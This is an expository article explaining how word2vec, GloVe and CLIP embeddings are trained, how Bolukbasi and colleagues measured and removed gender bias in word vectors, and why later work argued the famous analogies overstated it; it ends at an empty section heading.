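# Gender bias in word embeddings and whether it carries over to image-text embeddings

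## How word embeddings and image-text embeddings are made, and what could carry over

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. An image-text embedding extends this to pictures by giving each image and each piece of text a vector in one shared space, where a photograph should lie close to its caption. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. People also use the name for models that other groups have since trained by the same method.

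In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that word embeddings encode gender stereotypes, and researchers have since argued about how to measure the effect. CLIP learns image-text embeddings from captioned images on the web, so one might expect them to encode the same stereotypes. How reasonable that expectation is depends on how each kind of embedding is made.

Image-text encoders, the parts of such models that turn an image or a text into a vector, are widely used. For search, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes CLIP training at industrial scale, with tests on retrieving advertisements and short videos. Newer search models often build on full vision-language models instead, according to *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026). The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists image generation among CLIP's other uses. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision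 Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most assistants that answer questions about pictures still rely on a separately pretrained vision encoder, commonly CLIP's successor SigLIP 2. Some assistants now work without one, including Gemma 4 12B, which Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) examined in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*

### Vectors from neighbouring words

The most influential recipe for word embeddings is word2vec, from a team at Google. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe its "skip-gram" version. The program moves along a text and takes each word together with the few words on either side of it. Every word in the vocabulary has two vectors, one for its role as the centre word and one for its role as a neighbour. For each pair that occurs in the text, the program adjusts the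 two vectors so that their dot product rises (to get a dot product, multiply the matching entries and add up the results). It then draws k words at random as false neighbours and adjusts those vectors so that their dot products with the centre word fall. For one centre word, the quantity to maximise is

log σ(v·c) + log σ(−v·n₁) + … + log σ(−v·nₖ)

where v is the centre word's vector, c the true neighbour's, n₁ to nₖ those of the random words, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Mikolov and colleagues ran this on a billion words of news and obtained vectors of 300 numbers for a vocabulary of 692,000 words. Nobody gave the program a definition of "nurse". If "nurse" stands near "she" more often than near "he" in the news, that fact goes into its vector along with everything else about the word's surroundings.

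GloVe, a rival from Stanford, starts from a table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first count how often each word j appears near each word i across the whole text, and write the count Xᵢⱼ. They argue that meaning shows up in ratios of these frequencies. In a text of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios were close to 1. GloVe then fits vectors w and w̃, plus an adjustment b for each word, so that

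wᵢ·w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

by minimising the squared error over all pairs that occur, with less weight on rare pairs because their counts are noisy.

Both methods draw on the same statistic, pointwise mutual information. It is defined as log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] and measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. If "nurse" and "she" appear together twice as often as chance predicts, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) explains that word2vec reaches its optimum when the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector equals their pointwise mutual information minus log k. In practice the fit is approximate, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with hundreds of thousands of rows.

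To compare two finished vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Take invented vectors with two entries each: she = (1, 2), he = (2, 1), nurse = (2, 6). The dot product of "she" and "nurse" is 1×2 + 2×6 = 14, the lengths are √5 and √40, and the cosine is 14/14.14 = 0.99. For "he" and "nurse" it is 10/14.14 = 0.71. Doubling the vector for "nurse" to (4, 12) changes neither score, because only direction counts. The difference of 0.28 between the two cosines is the raw material of most bias tests.

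Word vectors also support a kind of arithmetic. Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word, if the search excludes the three input words (an exclusion that later became contentious). The best-known case is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands near "queen". Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives the usual intuition. For most context words, the ratio of their frequency near "man" to their frequency near "woman" is roughly the same as for "king" and "queen". Both ratios are about 1 for "sleep" or "food", but not for "dress" or "he".

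Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, turn this intuition into a model. They treat each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, and assume that each attribute affects the word's surroundings independently. The logarithm of the co-occurrence table then becomes a sum over attributes, and switching one attribute shifts any word's vector by the same amount. The model also explains an earlier finding that the analogies survive even when every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen", is deleted from the data. Real words do not fit these assumptions exactly, but the model agreed well with counts from Wikipedia. If the model is right, gender in word vectors comes from patterns spread across the whole text, so deleting a few sentences would not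 remove it.

### Vectors from captioned images

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. A final step scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. The networks share no parameters, but they are trained together to reduce the same quantity, called the contrastive loss.

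For a batch of N pairs, let xᵢ be the vector of image i, yᵢ the vector of its caption, and τ a positive number, the temperature. The loss has one half for each direction:

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) ]

L = ½ [ L(image→text) + L(text→image) ]

The fraction in the first line is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second line does the same for the right image given a caption.

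Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and the encoders currently yield these (invented) cosines:

| | "a nurse at a bedside" | "a mechanic fixing a motorcycle" | "a bowl of oranges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the nurse | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the mechanic | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Photo of the oranges | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The matching pairs are on the diagonal. Dividing the top row by the temperature τ, which was 0.07 at the start of CLIP's training, gives 4.29, 3.14 and 1.43. Exponentiating these gives 72.7, 23.2 and 4.2, which add up to about 100. The nurse's own caption therefore gets a probability of 72.7/100 = 0.73, and the row contributes −log 0.73 = 0.32 to the loss. The mechanic's photo contributes 0.35 and the oranges 0.10, for an average of 0.26. The columns also average 0.26, so the loss for the batch is 0.26. Giving all three options equal probability would produce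 a loss of 1.10. The temperature, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply the model separates close scores. At CLIP's final value of 0.01, the same top row would give the right caption a probability above 0.999.

Training then changes both encoders so that the scores on the diagonal rise relative to the rest. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each photograph was compared with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), the only supervision is which image belongs with which text. If the same batch contains a second photograph of a nurse with its own caption, that photograph counts as a mismatch for the first caption, just as the photograph of oranges does.

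A stereotype can enter at this step. In the example, the nurse's photo most needs separating from the mechanic's caption, and any visible difference can help, such as the uniform, the bed or the motorcycle. The sex of the people can also help if, across many batches, the captions that mention nurses mostly accompany pictures of women. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) draws the same lesson from the formula. It argues that the updates depend only on what occurs together in a batch, common captions dominate, and the model never sees a demographic label, so any social signal has to come in through the text. The text need not contain a gendered word, though, since "nurse" next to a photograph of a woman is enough.

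The best theoretical reason to expect similar associations in word2vec and CLIP is that both are trained toward the same measure of co-occurrence, pointwise mutual information. Word2vec approximates it for pairs of words. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) restate a proof that CLIP's loss is lowest when the cosine divided by τ equals the pointwise mutual information of image and text, up to a constant.

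This reason has limits, however. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that a cosine, limited to the range from −1 to 1, cannot reproduce the true values, yet works better in practice than an unbounded dot product. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 stretches the range to ±100, which partly answers the objection. But Uesaka and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a trained model may miss the optimum, partly because a single vector may not describe each item well enough. Also, "nurse" occurs thousands of times in a text collection, whereas a given photograph may occur only once, so CLIP has to generalise from similar photographs. The formula for the optimum does not specify how it does so.

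### Where the two kinds of embedding part ways

Word2vec gives each word one vector, which a researcher can look up. CLIP's text encoder instead computes a vector for a whole string, so "nurse" and "a photo of a nurse" get different vectors. The wording also affects ordinary image classification. A label such as "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and single-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues found that putting each label in the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 1.3 percentage points. A bias score from CLIP therefore applies to a word in a particular sentence, and may change if the sentence does.

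The texts also differ in subject matter. News text covers what people do, think and say about one another, much of which a camera couldn't record, while CLIP's texts are usually full sentences that describe the image in some way. A stereotype about who is ambitious is therefore less likely to appear in CLIP's texts than one about who wears a white coat. Gender, however, is often visible in a photograph even when the caption doesn't mention it. OpenAI also shaped the collection by searching for pairs whose text matched any of 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. This cap evens out the number of pictures per topic but doesn't control who appears in them.

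Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found the image vectors and text vectors in completely separate regions of their shared space, a separation called the modality gap. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart in a space where every vector lies on a sphere of radius 1. Each group was tightly bunched, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore about average for two captions, but the same score would mean something different for an image and a caption. Comparing one image with two captions is safer, because any offset the captions share largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

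Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting values of the two encoders, which place their outputs in different narrow cones, and to a loss that then keeps them apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and flaws in the training data. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) tested the role of the starting values. They gave two encoders identical initial weights and fed both altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no gap at first and neither encoder handled text. At a low temperature, the outputs separated almost at once. This shows that the loss alone can create a gap, but an experiment with small networks and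 digits cannot show how much each cause contributes in CLIP.

Their explanation depends on a feature of the loss that also matters for bias. The loss compares images only with texts, never images with images or texts with texts, so training can push mismatched pairs apart by moving the image embeddings away from the text embeddings. The similarity between two captions in CLIP is therefore a by-product of training, whereas word2vec was designed to capture similarity between words.

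### Four things that could carry over

The claim that gender bias "carries over" from word embeddings to image-text embeddings can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Bias carrying over can mean that the same associations appear in image-text embeddings, with "nurse" closer to women than to men and "engineer" closer to men. In CLIP, each association can be measured in several ways, because women and nurses can each be represented by words or photographs.

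A stronger claim is that image-text embeddings share the geometry of word embeddings. In word embeddings, researchers look for a gender direction, a line along which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ most, and for analogies that work by addition and subtraction. A model can have gender associations without either. For example, it could place nurses near women even if no single line accounted for gender in every case. The additive argument of Korchinski and colleagues concerns single words and their neighbours, and CLIP's encoders are far from linear. However, Mikolov and colleagues noted early on that some highly non-linear networks also produced vectors with linear structure.

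Hard debiasing, a remedy for gender bias in word embeddings, might also work on image-text embeddings, or fail in the same way. It removes the gender direction from words that ought to be neutral and makes both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally distant from those neutral words. An engineer can edit word2vec's table of vectors once, but an edit to CLIP has to apply to every caption and image that anyone may later submit. Because of the modality gap, a gender direction found among texts also may not fit the images.

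Finally, bias could have the **same consequences in use**. Word embeddings are usually inputs to another trained system, which may amplify a bias in the vectors or be unaffected by it. CLIP's cosine similarities often determine the output directly. In zero-shot classification, an image gets the label whose vector is closest to its own, and an image search can rank results by the same score, so a bias in the vectors can directly affect what the user sees. In an assistant, a language model produces the answer from the encoder's output, so the link between the vectors and what the user sees is weaker again.

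## The case that word embeddings encode gender stereotypes

The best-known evidence for gender bias in word embeddings comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They argue that the geometry of the vectors reflects gender stereotypes and that a single direction captures most of their gender information. They also argue that an engineer can use this direction to remove the stereotypes while keeping the vectors useful.

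Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with vectors that Google had published and many programmers already used. Google had run word2vec on about 100 billion words of news, which gave 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. News seemed likely to contain little gender bias, since professional journalists write much of it. From the 50,000 most frequent entries, the researchers kept only lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 letters, which left 26,377. They scaled every vector to length 1.

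The paper counts a word as biased if it ought to be neutral but its distances to "woman" and "man" differ. It is not enough that "nurse" lies near "woman", since all three words refer to people and "nurse" is fairly near "man" too. "Brother" should be closer to "man", because being male is part of its meaning. The paper calls such words gender-specific and treats all others as gender-neutral.

Counting neighbouring words would not have found these biases. The phrase "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", because people tend not to state what everyone assumes, so a count would make "nurse" more male than "quarterback". Yet "nurse" is closer to "female" in the embedding, which the paper attributes to training that draws on indirect patterns across a very large text.

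### Occupations and analogies

The simplest test in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" places occupations on a line from "he" to "she". The line's direction is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he", scaled to length 1, and an occupation's position is the dot product of its vector with that direction. The occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite. Those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. The list excluded words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender.

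To check whether this order matches stereotypes people recognise, the authors hired US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Ten workers labelled each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The authors asked them to report their culture's stereotypes rather than their own views, expecting this to give more consistent and candid answers. The Spearman correlation between the ratings and the positions on the line was 0.51, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The authors call this correlation strong, though many occupations must still rank quite differently on the two lists.

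Agreement between embeddings was closer. The order of the occupations on the she–he line in word2vec vectors trained on Google News correlated at 0.81 with their order in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The pattern is therefore not specific to Google News or word2vec. The confirmation is only partly independent, however, because both methods fit much the same co-occurrence statistics.

The analogies made the paper famous. The "homemaker" of the title completes a puzzle of the "king" and "queen" kind, with its contentious exclusion of the input words, but Bolukbasi and colleagues designed a different procedure for their main test. It starts from "she" and "he" alone and searches for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same way:

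S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores well if the step from y to x runs nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The condition on the right ensures that x and y are also similar in meaning. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or a cosine of 0.5. Without this limit, the best partner for "she" is nearly always "her", whatever word is paired with "he", because "her" is so strongly feminine.

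Ten workers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. They said whether the pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. A few of the votes:

| Pair (she–he) | Votes for "appropriate" | Votes for "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|
| midwife–doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing–carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse–surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| hairdresser–barber | 6 | 5 |
| lovely–brilliant | 0 | 4 |
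| queen–king | 10 | 0 |

The paper reports that at least five of the ten workers called 72 pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because the published votes show 29 pairs with six or more votes for stereotype and 38 with five or more. In Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), one of the paper's authors lists brilliant–lovely among the "blatantly sexist" results, but only four of the ten workers saw a stereotype in it.

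In an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, the same team (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) had workers judge the top 1,000 pairs. Workers saw a stereotype in 21% of all judgments and found the pair nonsensical in 32%. All ten workers saw a stereotype in surgeon–nurse, accountant–paralegal and architect–interior designer, while 505 pairs received no stereotype votes.

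These percentages describe only the pairs that the formula selected as lining up best with "she" and "he", out of nearly 350 million possible pairs in a vocabulary of 26,377 words. They show that stereotypes are prominent among the most gendered pairs in the embedding, but not how common they are among the rest. The paper uses other measures for that.

### The gender direction and direct bias

A line through "she" and "he" depends on the quirks of those two words. "Man" would be worse, since it is also an exclamation and a verb. "Grandfather" has a legal sense ("to grandfather a regulation") that "grandmother" lacks. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" therefore combines ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

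They first checked whether each pair matches people's understanding of gender. Workers supplied words that are gendered by definition, such as "menswear", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then predicted each word's gender from whichever member of a pair was closer to it. With she–he, the prediction was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Mary–John was less accurate for definitional words (75%) and about as accurate for stereotyped ones (87%). Distance to "she" and "he" therefore predicts the stereotyped gender of words like "sewing" almost as accurately as the defined gender of words like "waitress".

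The authors obtained a single direction from the ten pairs by principal component analysis, a method that finds the lines along which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair, take the midpoint μ of the two vectors and subtract it from both. This leaves two opposite arrows that show how the pair differs. The gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that makes the sum of

(g · (w − μ))²

as large as possible over all twenty words w, where μ is the midpoint of the pair to which w belongs. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, g would account for all the variation. In fact it accounted for most of it, and far more than any other component. When the authors replaced the ten differences with random vectors, the shares declined gradually, with no component standing out.

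The paper is inconsistent about centring each pair on its midpoint. One passage describes taking the principal components of the ten differences. The developers of Responsibly, an open-source library that reimplements the method, call this a mistake because the paper's own code centres each pair on its midpoint. The centring matters because an ordinary principal component analysis of the differences would begin by subtracting their average, which is largely the gender direction itself.

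Later work suggests that gender has a main direction in word embeddings but is not confined to it. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) studied GloVe, word2vec and FastText word embeddings. They report that the first component, which is the main direction, explained about 48% of the variance between gendered pairs, and that the first five together explained nearly 80%.

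With g in hand, the authors define the direct bias of an embedding over a set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where |N| is the number of words and the sum runs over all w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with the gender direction counts in full, however slight, which might suit a system that ranks college applicants. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its overlap. Over 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, the authors obtained 0.08 with c = 1, and Responsibly's reimplementation gives 0.073.

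The paper concludes that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But the average cosine, 0.08, is small. It means an angle of about 85 degrees, close to no relation, and vectors of 300 numbers pointing in random directions would average about 0.05. The average also ignores sign, so it doesn't show whether the leanings match any stereotype. The evidence for that has to come from the ranking of occupations and the workers' ratings.

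### Indirect bias

"Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. Deleting "she", "he" and every other gendered word from the vocabulary would not change this. This is called indirect bias. It is harder to measure because two words with the same gender leaning may be similar for legitimate reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry", for example, both lean male, but their meanings are enough to explain their similarity.

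To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the authors split each vector w into a part along the gender direction, (w·g)g, and a remainder w⊥. They then compare the similarity of two words before and after dropping the gender part:

β(w, v) = [ w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ] / (w·v)

For example, if two words have a cosine similarity of 0.30 and removing the gender component lowers it to 0.10, β is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. The reported β for "receptionist" and "softball" is also 67%.

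They placed all the occupations on a line from "football" to "softball". The five nearest the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". For "pitcher", β was −1%, as one would hope, since pitchers play softball. It was 20% for "bookkeeper", 29% for "registered nurse" and 35% for "waitress". At the football end, β was 2% for "footballer", 31% for "businessman" and 42% for "maestro".

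β detects only gender that lies along g. If the link between "receptionist" and "softball" owes something to gender in a way that the ten pairs do not capture, the formula counts that part as legitimate. The authors acknowledge that they had no ground truth for indirect bias. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg later argued that debiasing leaves much of it in place.

### Hard debiasing, step by step

Ben Schmidt, a digital-humanities scholar, removed gender from a word embedding before Bolukbasi and colleagues did. His blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (October 2015) used a word2vec model trained on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors. He subtracted from every word's vector whatever it shared with the differences he–she and man–woman, which moved "guy" from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth. He then looked for words that matched once gender was removed.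 The pairs included man–woman and uncle–aunt, but also surgeon–nurse, genius–goddess and philosopher–sociologist. Schmidt wanted to understand how students write about their teachers, not to repair the vectors for other uses.

Schmidt's operation removes gender from both "grandmother" and "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues, who cite his post as independent work, wanted to remove it from "nurse" but keep it in "grandmother". Their method, hard debiasing, has three steps, which are easiest to follow in an invented embedding with two numbers per word.

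The first step finds the gender direction, g. Let she = (0.8, 0.6) and he = (−0.8, 0.6). Their midpoint is (0, 0.6), and subtracting it from each leaves (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). Both vectors lie on the horizontal axis, so g = (1, 0), and the first coordinate of each word's vector is its gender component. With ten real pairs, the vectors do not all lie on one line, so the method uses principal components to find g.

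The second step, "neutralize", subtracts the gender component from the vector of every gender-neutral word and stretches the remainder back to length 1. For example, if "babysit" is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting its gender component gives (0, 0.8), which is then stretched to (0, 1). Its cosine was 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he" before the change, and is 0.6 with both afterward.

Neutralizing alone does not fix every pair. Let grandmother = (0.28, 0.96) and grandfather = (−0.6, 0.8). Their second numbers also differ, so the neutralized "babysit" is still closer to "grandmother", with a similarity of 0.96 against 0.80. The paper treats this kind of remaining difference as a gender bias specific to "grandmother".

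The third step, "equalize", removes it. For a pair with midpoint μ, let ν be μ without its gender component. Each word w in the pair then becomes

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

where the subscript g marks the part of a vector along the gender direction. In the example, μ = (−0.16, 0.88) and ν = (0, 0.88). Each word has to have length 1, which leaves √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.47 for the gender component. "Grandmother" lies on the female side of the midpoint and gets +0.47, and "grandfather" gets −0.47.

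| | Original | After neutralize | After equalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| grandmother | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.47, 0.88) |
| grandfather | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.47, 0.88) |
| Cosine of babysit and grandmother | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Cosine of babysit and grandfather | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

"Grandmother" and "grandfather" now differ only along g, so the analogy "she is to grandmother as he is to grandfather" still holds. With only two numbers per word, every neutral word ends up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but the real embedding has 299 other dimensions left to distinguish "babysit" from "carpentry".

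Measuring from the midpoint instead of from zero matters for pairs like "male" and "female". In the Google News vectors, both words fall on the female side of g. The authors speculate that this is because of phrases such as "male nurse". If the algorithm only rescaled their gender components, the two words would receive identical vectors.

Hard debiasing also requires deciding which words are neutral. The authors searched a dictionary database for words whose definitions mention terms such as "female" or "son", then picked by hand 218 that they judged gender-specific. They had web search in mind and treated doubtful cases as neutral, so clothing counts as neutral because people of any gender may wear any of it. A classifier trained on the 218 words extended the list to 6,449 of the three million entries. The authors concede that the choice is subjective and should depend on the application.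 Their list includes "housewife", "handyman" and "ballerina" as gender-specific, so hard debiasing leaves those words as gendered as before.

Equalizing has a price. A program that predicts text ought to expect "to grandfather a regulation" more often than "to grandmother a regulation", and equalizing erases the difference. For such cases the authors offer soft debiasing, which looks for one linear transformation T of the whole embedding that minimises

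‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W holds the vectors of all words, N holds those of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words. A larger λ puts more weight on removing gender, and a very large λ has the same effect on neutral words as neutralising them. The paper uses λ = 0.2.

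### What changed after debiasing

Workers voted in the same way on 150 new she–he pairs generated from the hard-debiased vectors. They judged 6% of these pairs to be stereotyped, down from 19% with the original vectors, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The original vectors complete "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased ones complete it with "physician". Soft debiasing reduced the number of stereotyped pairs by less. However, an early version of it in the workshop paper cut the variance of 88 stereotyped words along the he–she line from 0.02 to 0.001, even though the algorithm had not seen those words before.

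The vectors seemed to perform about as well after hard debiasing. On two benchmarks that test whether related words have similar vectors, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. On a standard set of analogies, the score stayed at 57.0.

The method guarantees much of the fall from 19% to 6%, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks. After the algorithm neutralizes "nurse" and "surgeon", the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to g, and after it equalizes "she" and "he", their difference lies exactly along g. The cosine between the two differences is therefore 0, so nurse–surgeon scores zero regardless of what else the vectors still encode about nurses. Only pairs with at least one exempt word can appear in the new list. This matches the published votes, in which nine pairs make up the 6%, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper,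 and all nine contain a word from the list of 218.

The softball example is more informative because all its words are supposed to be neutral. After hard debiasing, the five occupations nearest the softball end were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out, but "bookkeeper" remained. This is one example on one line, and the paper claims only "promising qualitative improvements".

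Kresin and colleagues repeated the removal on three embeddings and found a similar difference between measures. Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three. Scores on an association test, which compares groups of words with one another and does not use g, changed more slowly and unevenly. Removing more components barely reduced direct bias further and increasingly changed which words were neighbours.

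### The objection that the vectors only mirror society

One could accept these measurements and still argue that the vectors are not at fault. If most programmers are men, an accurate record of the language will link programming with men, and the proper remedy is to change society. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that computer systems increasingly rely on word embeddings, so less biased vectors may contribute in a small way to that change. They argue that software should at least not make the bias worse.

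"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" uses the example of a search engine to show how word embeddings could amplify bias. Carnegie Mellon University's directory listed 127 computer science students on nearly identical web pages that differed only in the names. Suppose someone searches for one of these students with an engine that uses word embeddings to find related terms. The embeddings generally improve results, for instance by identifying "graduate research assistant" as relevant. But they also place computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary", so John's page would rank above Mary's. This would make women, who are already scarce in the field, even harder to find. According to the Social Media Collective post, deleting names would not fully solve the problem, because "computer programmer" is also closer to "baseball" than to "gymnastics".

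The example is hypothetical. The researchers tested no search engine, and their workshop paper says they did not know whether any mainstream one used word embeddings. The example shows that embeddings can amplify bias, which is enough to answer the claim that they do no harm because they only reflect existing bias. It does not show how often amplification happens or how large it is.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had found similar prejudices in word embeddings, had a different objection to removing bias automatically. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Silicon Valley's Sexist Algorithms* (2016), he called the associations "not a bug but a feature", because a bias that is terrible in one application may be the information another needs. Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, partly agreed. NPR (2016) reported that he thought there were good reasons for some programs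 to keep gender associations, such as to target health advertisements or study the bias itself. He worried that programmers plug the vectors into larger systems without considering what they contain.

So both men thought the right treatment depends on the use, and the remaining disagreement is about the default. The paper recommends erring on the side of neutrality, on the grounds that amplifying discrimination is a worse risk than losing some statistical information. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore put a hard-debiased copy of the Google News vectors online as a replacement for the original.

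## The case that the gendered analogies overstated the evidence

"Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became the best-known example of bias in word embeddings, but it is weaker evidence than the less famous measurements in the same paper. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual software for solving analogies cannot return a word that appears in the question, so it cannot give the unbiased answer "computer programmer". When they removed this restriction, they got "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". They accept that word embeddings encode human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

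### An answer the software cannot give

The usual way to solve "a is to b as c is to ?" is a formula called 3COSADD. It picks the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

Computing "king" minus "man" plus "woman" amounts to looking for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". The standard code also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. This rule does no harm here, because the answer, "queen", has to be a new word. But in "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", the unbiased answer is "doctor", which the rule excludes.

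Some invented similarities show how much can depend on this:

| Candidate | Cosine with "doctor" | Cosine with "woman" | Cosine with "man" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| physician | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

"Doctor" scores a full point for its similarity to itself. "Nurse" scores 0.25 more than "doctor" across the two gender columns but 0.40 less in the first column, so "doctor" has the higher total. Once the rule excludes "doctor", the word scoring closest to "nurse" is "physician", and the same gender difference is enough to give "nurse" the highest total.

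Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return any word, and reran published examples on the Google News vectors:

| Query | Published answer | First answer without the ban | Second answer | Rank of the published answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : king, woman : ? | queen | king | queen | 2 |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | homemaker | 2 |
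| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | 2 |
| she : interior designer, he : ? | architect | interior designer | architect | 2 |
| she : sewing, he : ? | carpentry | sewing | woodworking | 4 |
| she : lovely, he : ? | brilliant | lovely | magnificent | 10 |

They also lifted the ban for the Google analogy set, a standard test of 19,544 puzzles on topics such as capitals, plurals and family terms. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21% overall, from 85% to 33% on family terms such as "boy" and "girl", and from 86% to 5% on plurals.

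The fall in accuracy also limits what we can conclude from the new answers. Without the ban, the software completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", but that doesn't show that the embedding fails to link queens with women. For the same reason, getting "doctor" as the top answer doesn't show that the embedding is neutral about doctors. "Queen" and "homemaker" both come second, behind the input word. Banning the input word is a fair way to test whether the embedding has learned "queen", because a female king has a different title. But a female programmer is still a programmer, so the ban can't show that the embedding ranks "homemaker" above "computer programmer".

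### How much the nearest neighbours contribute

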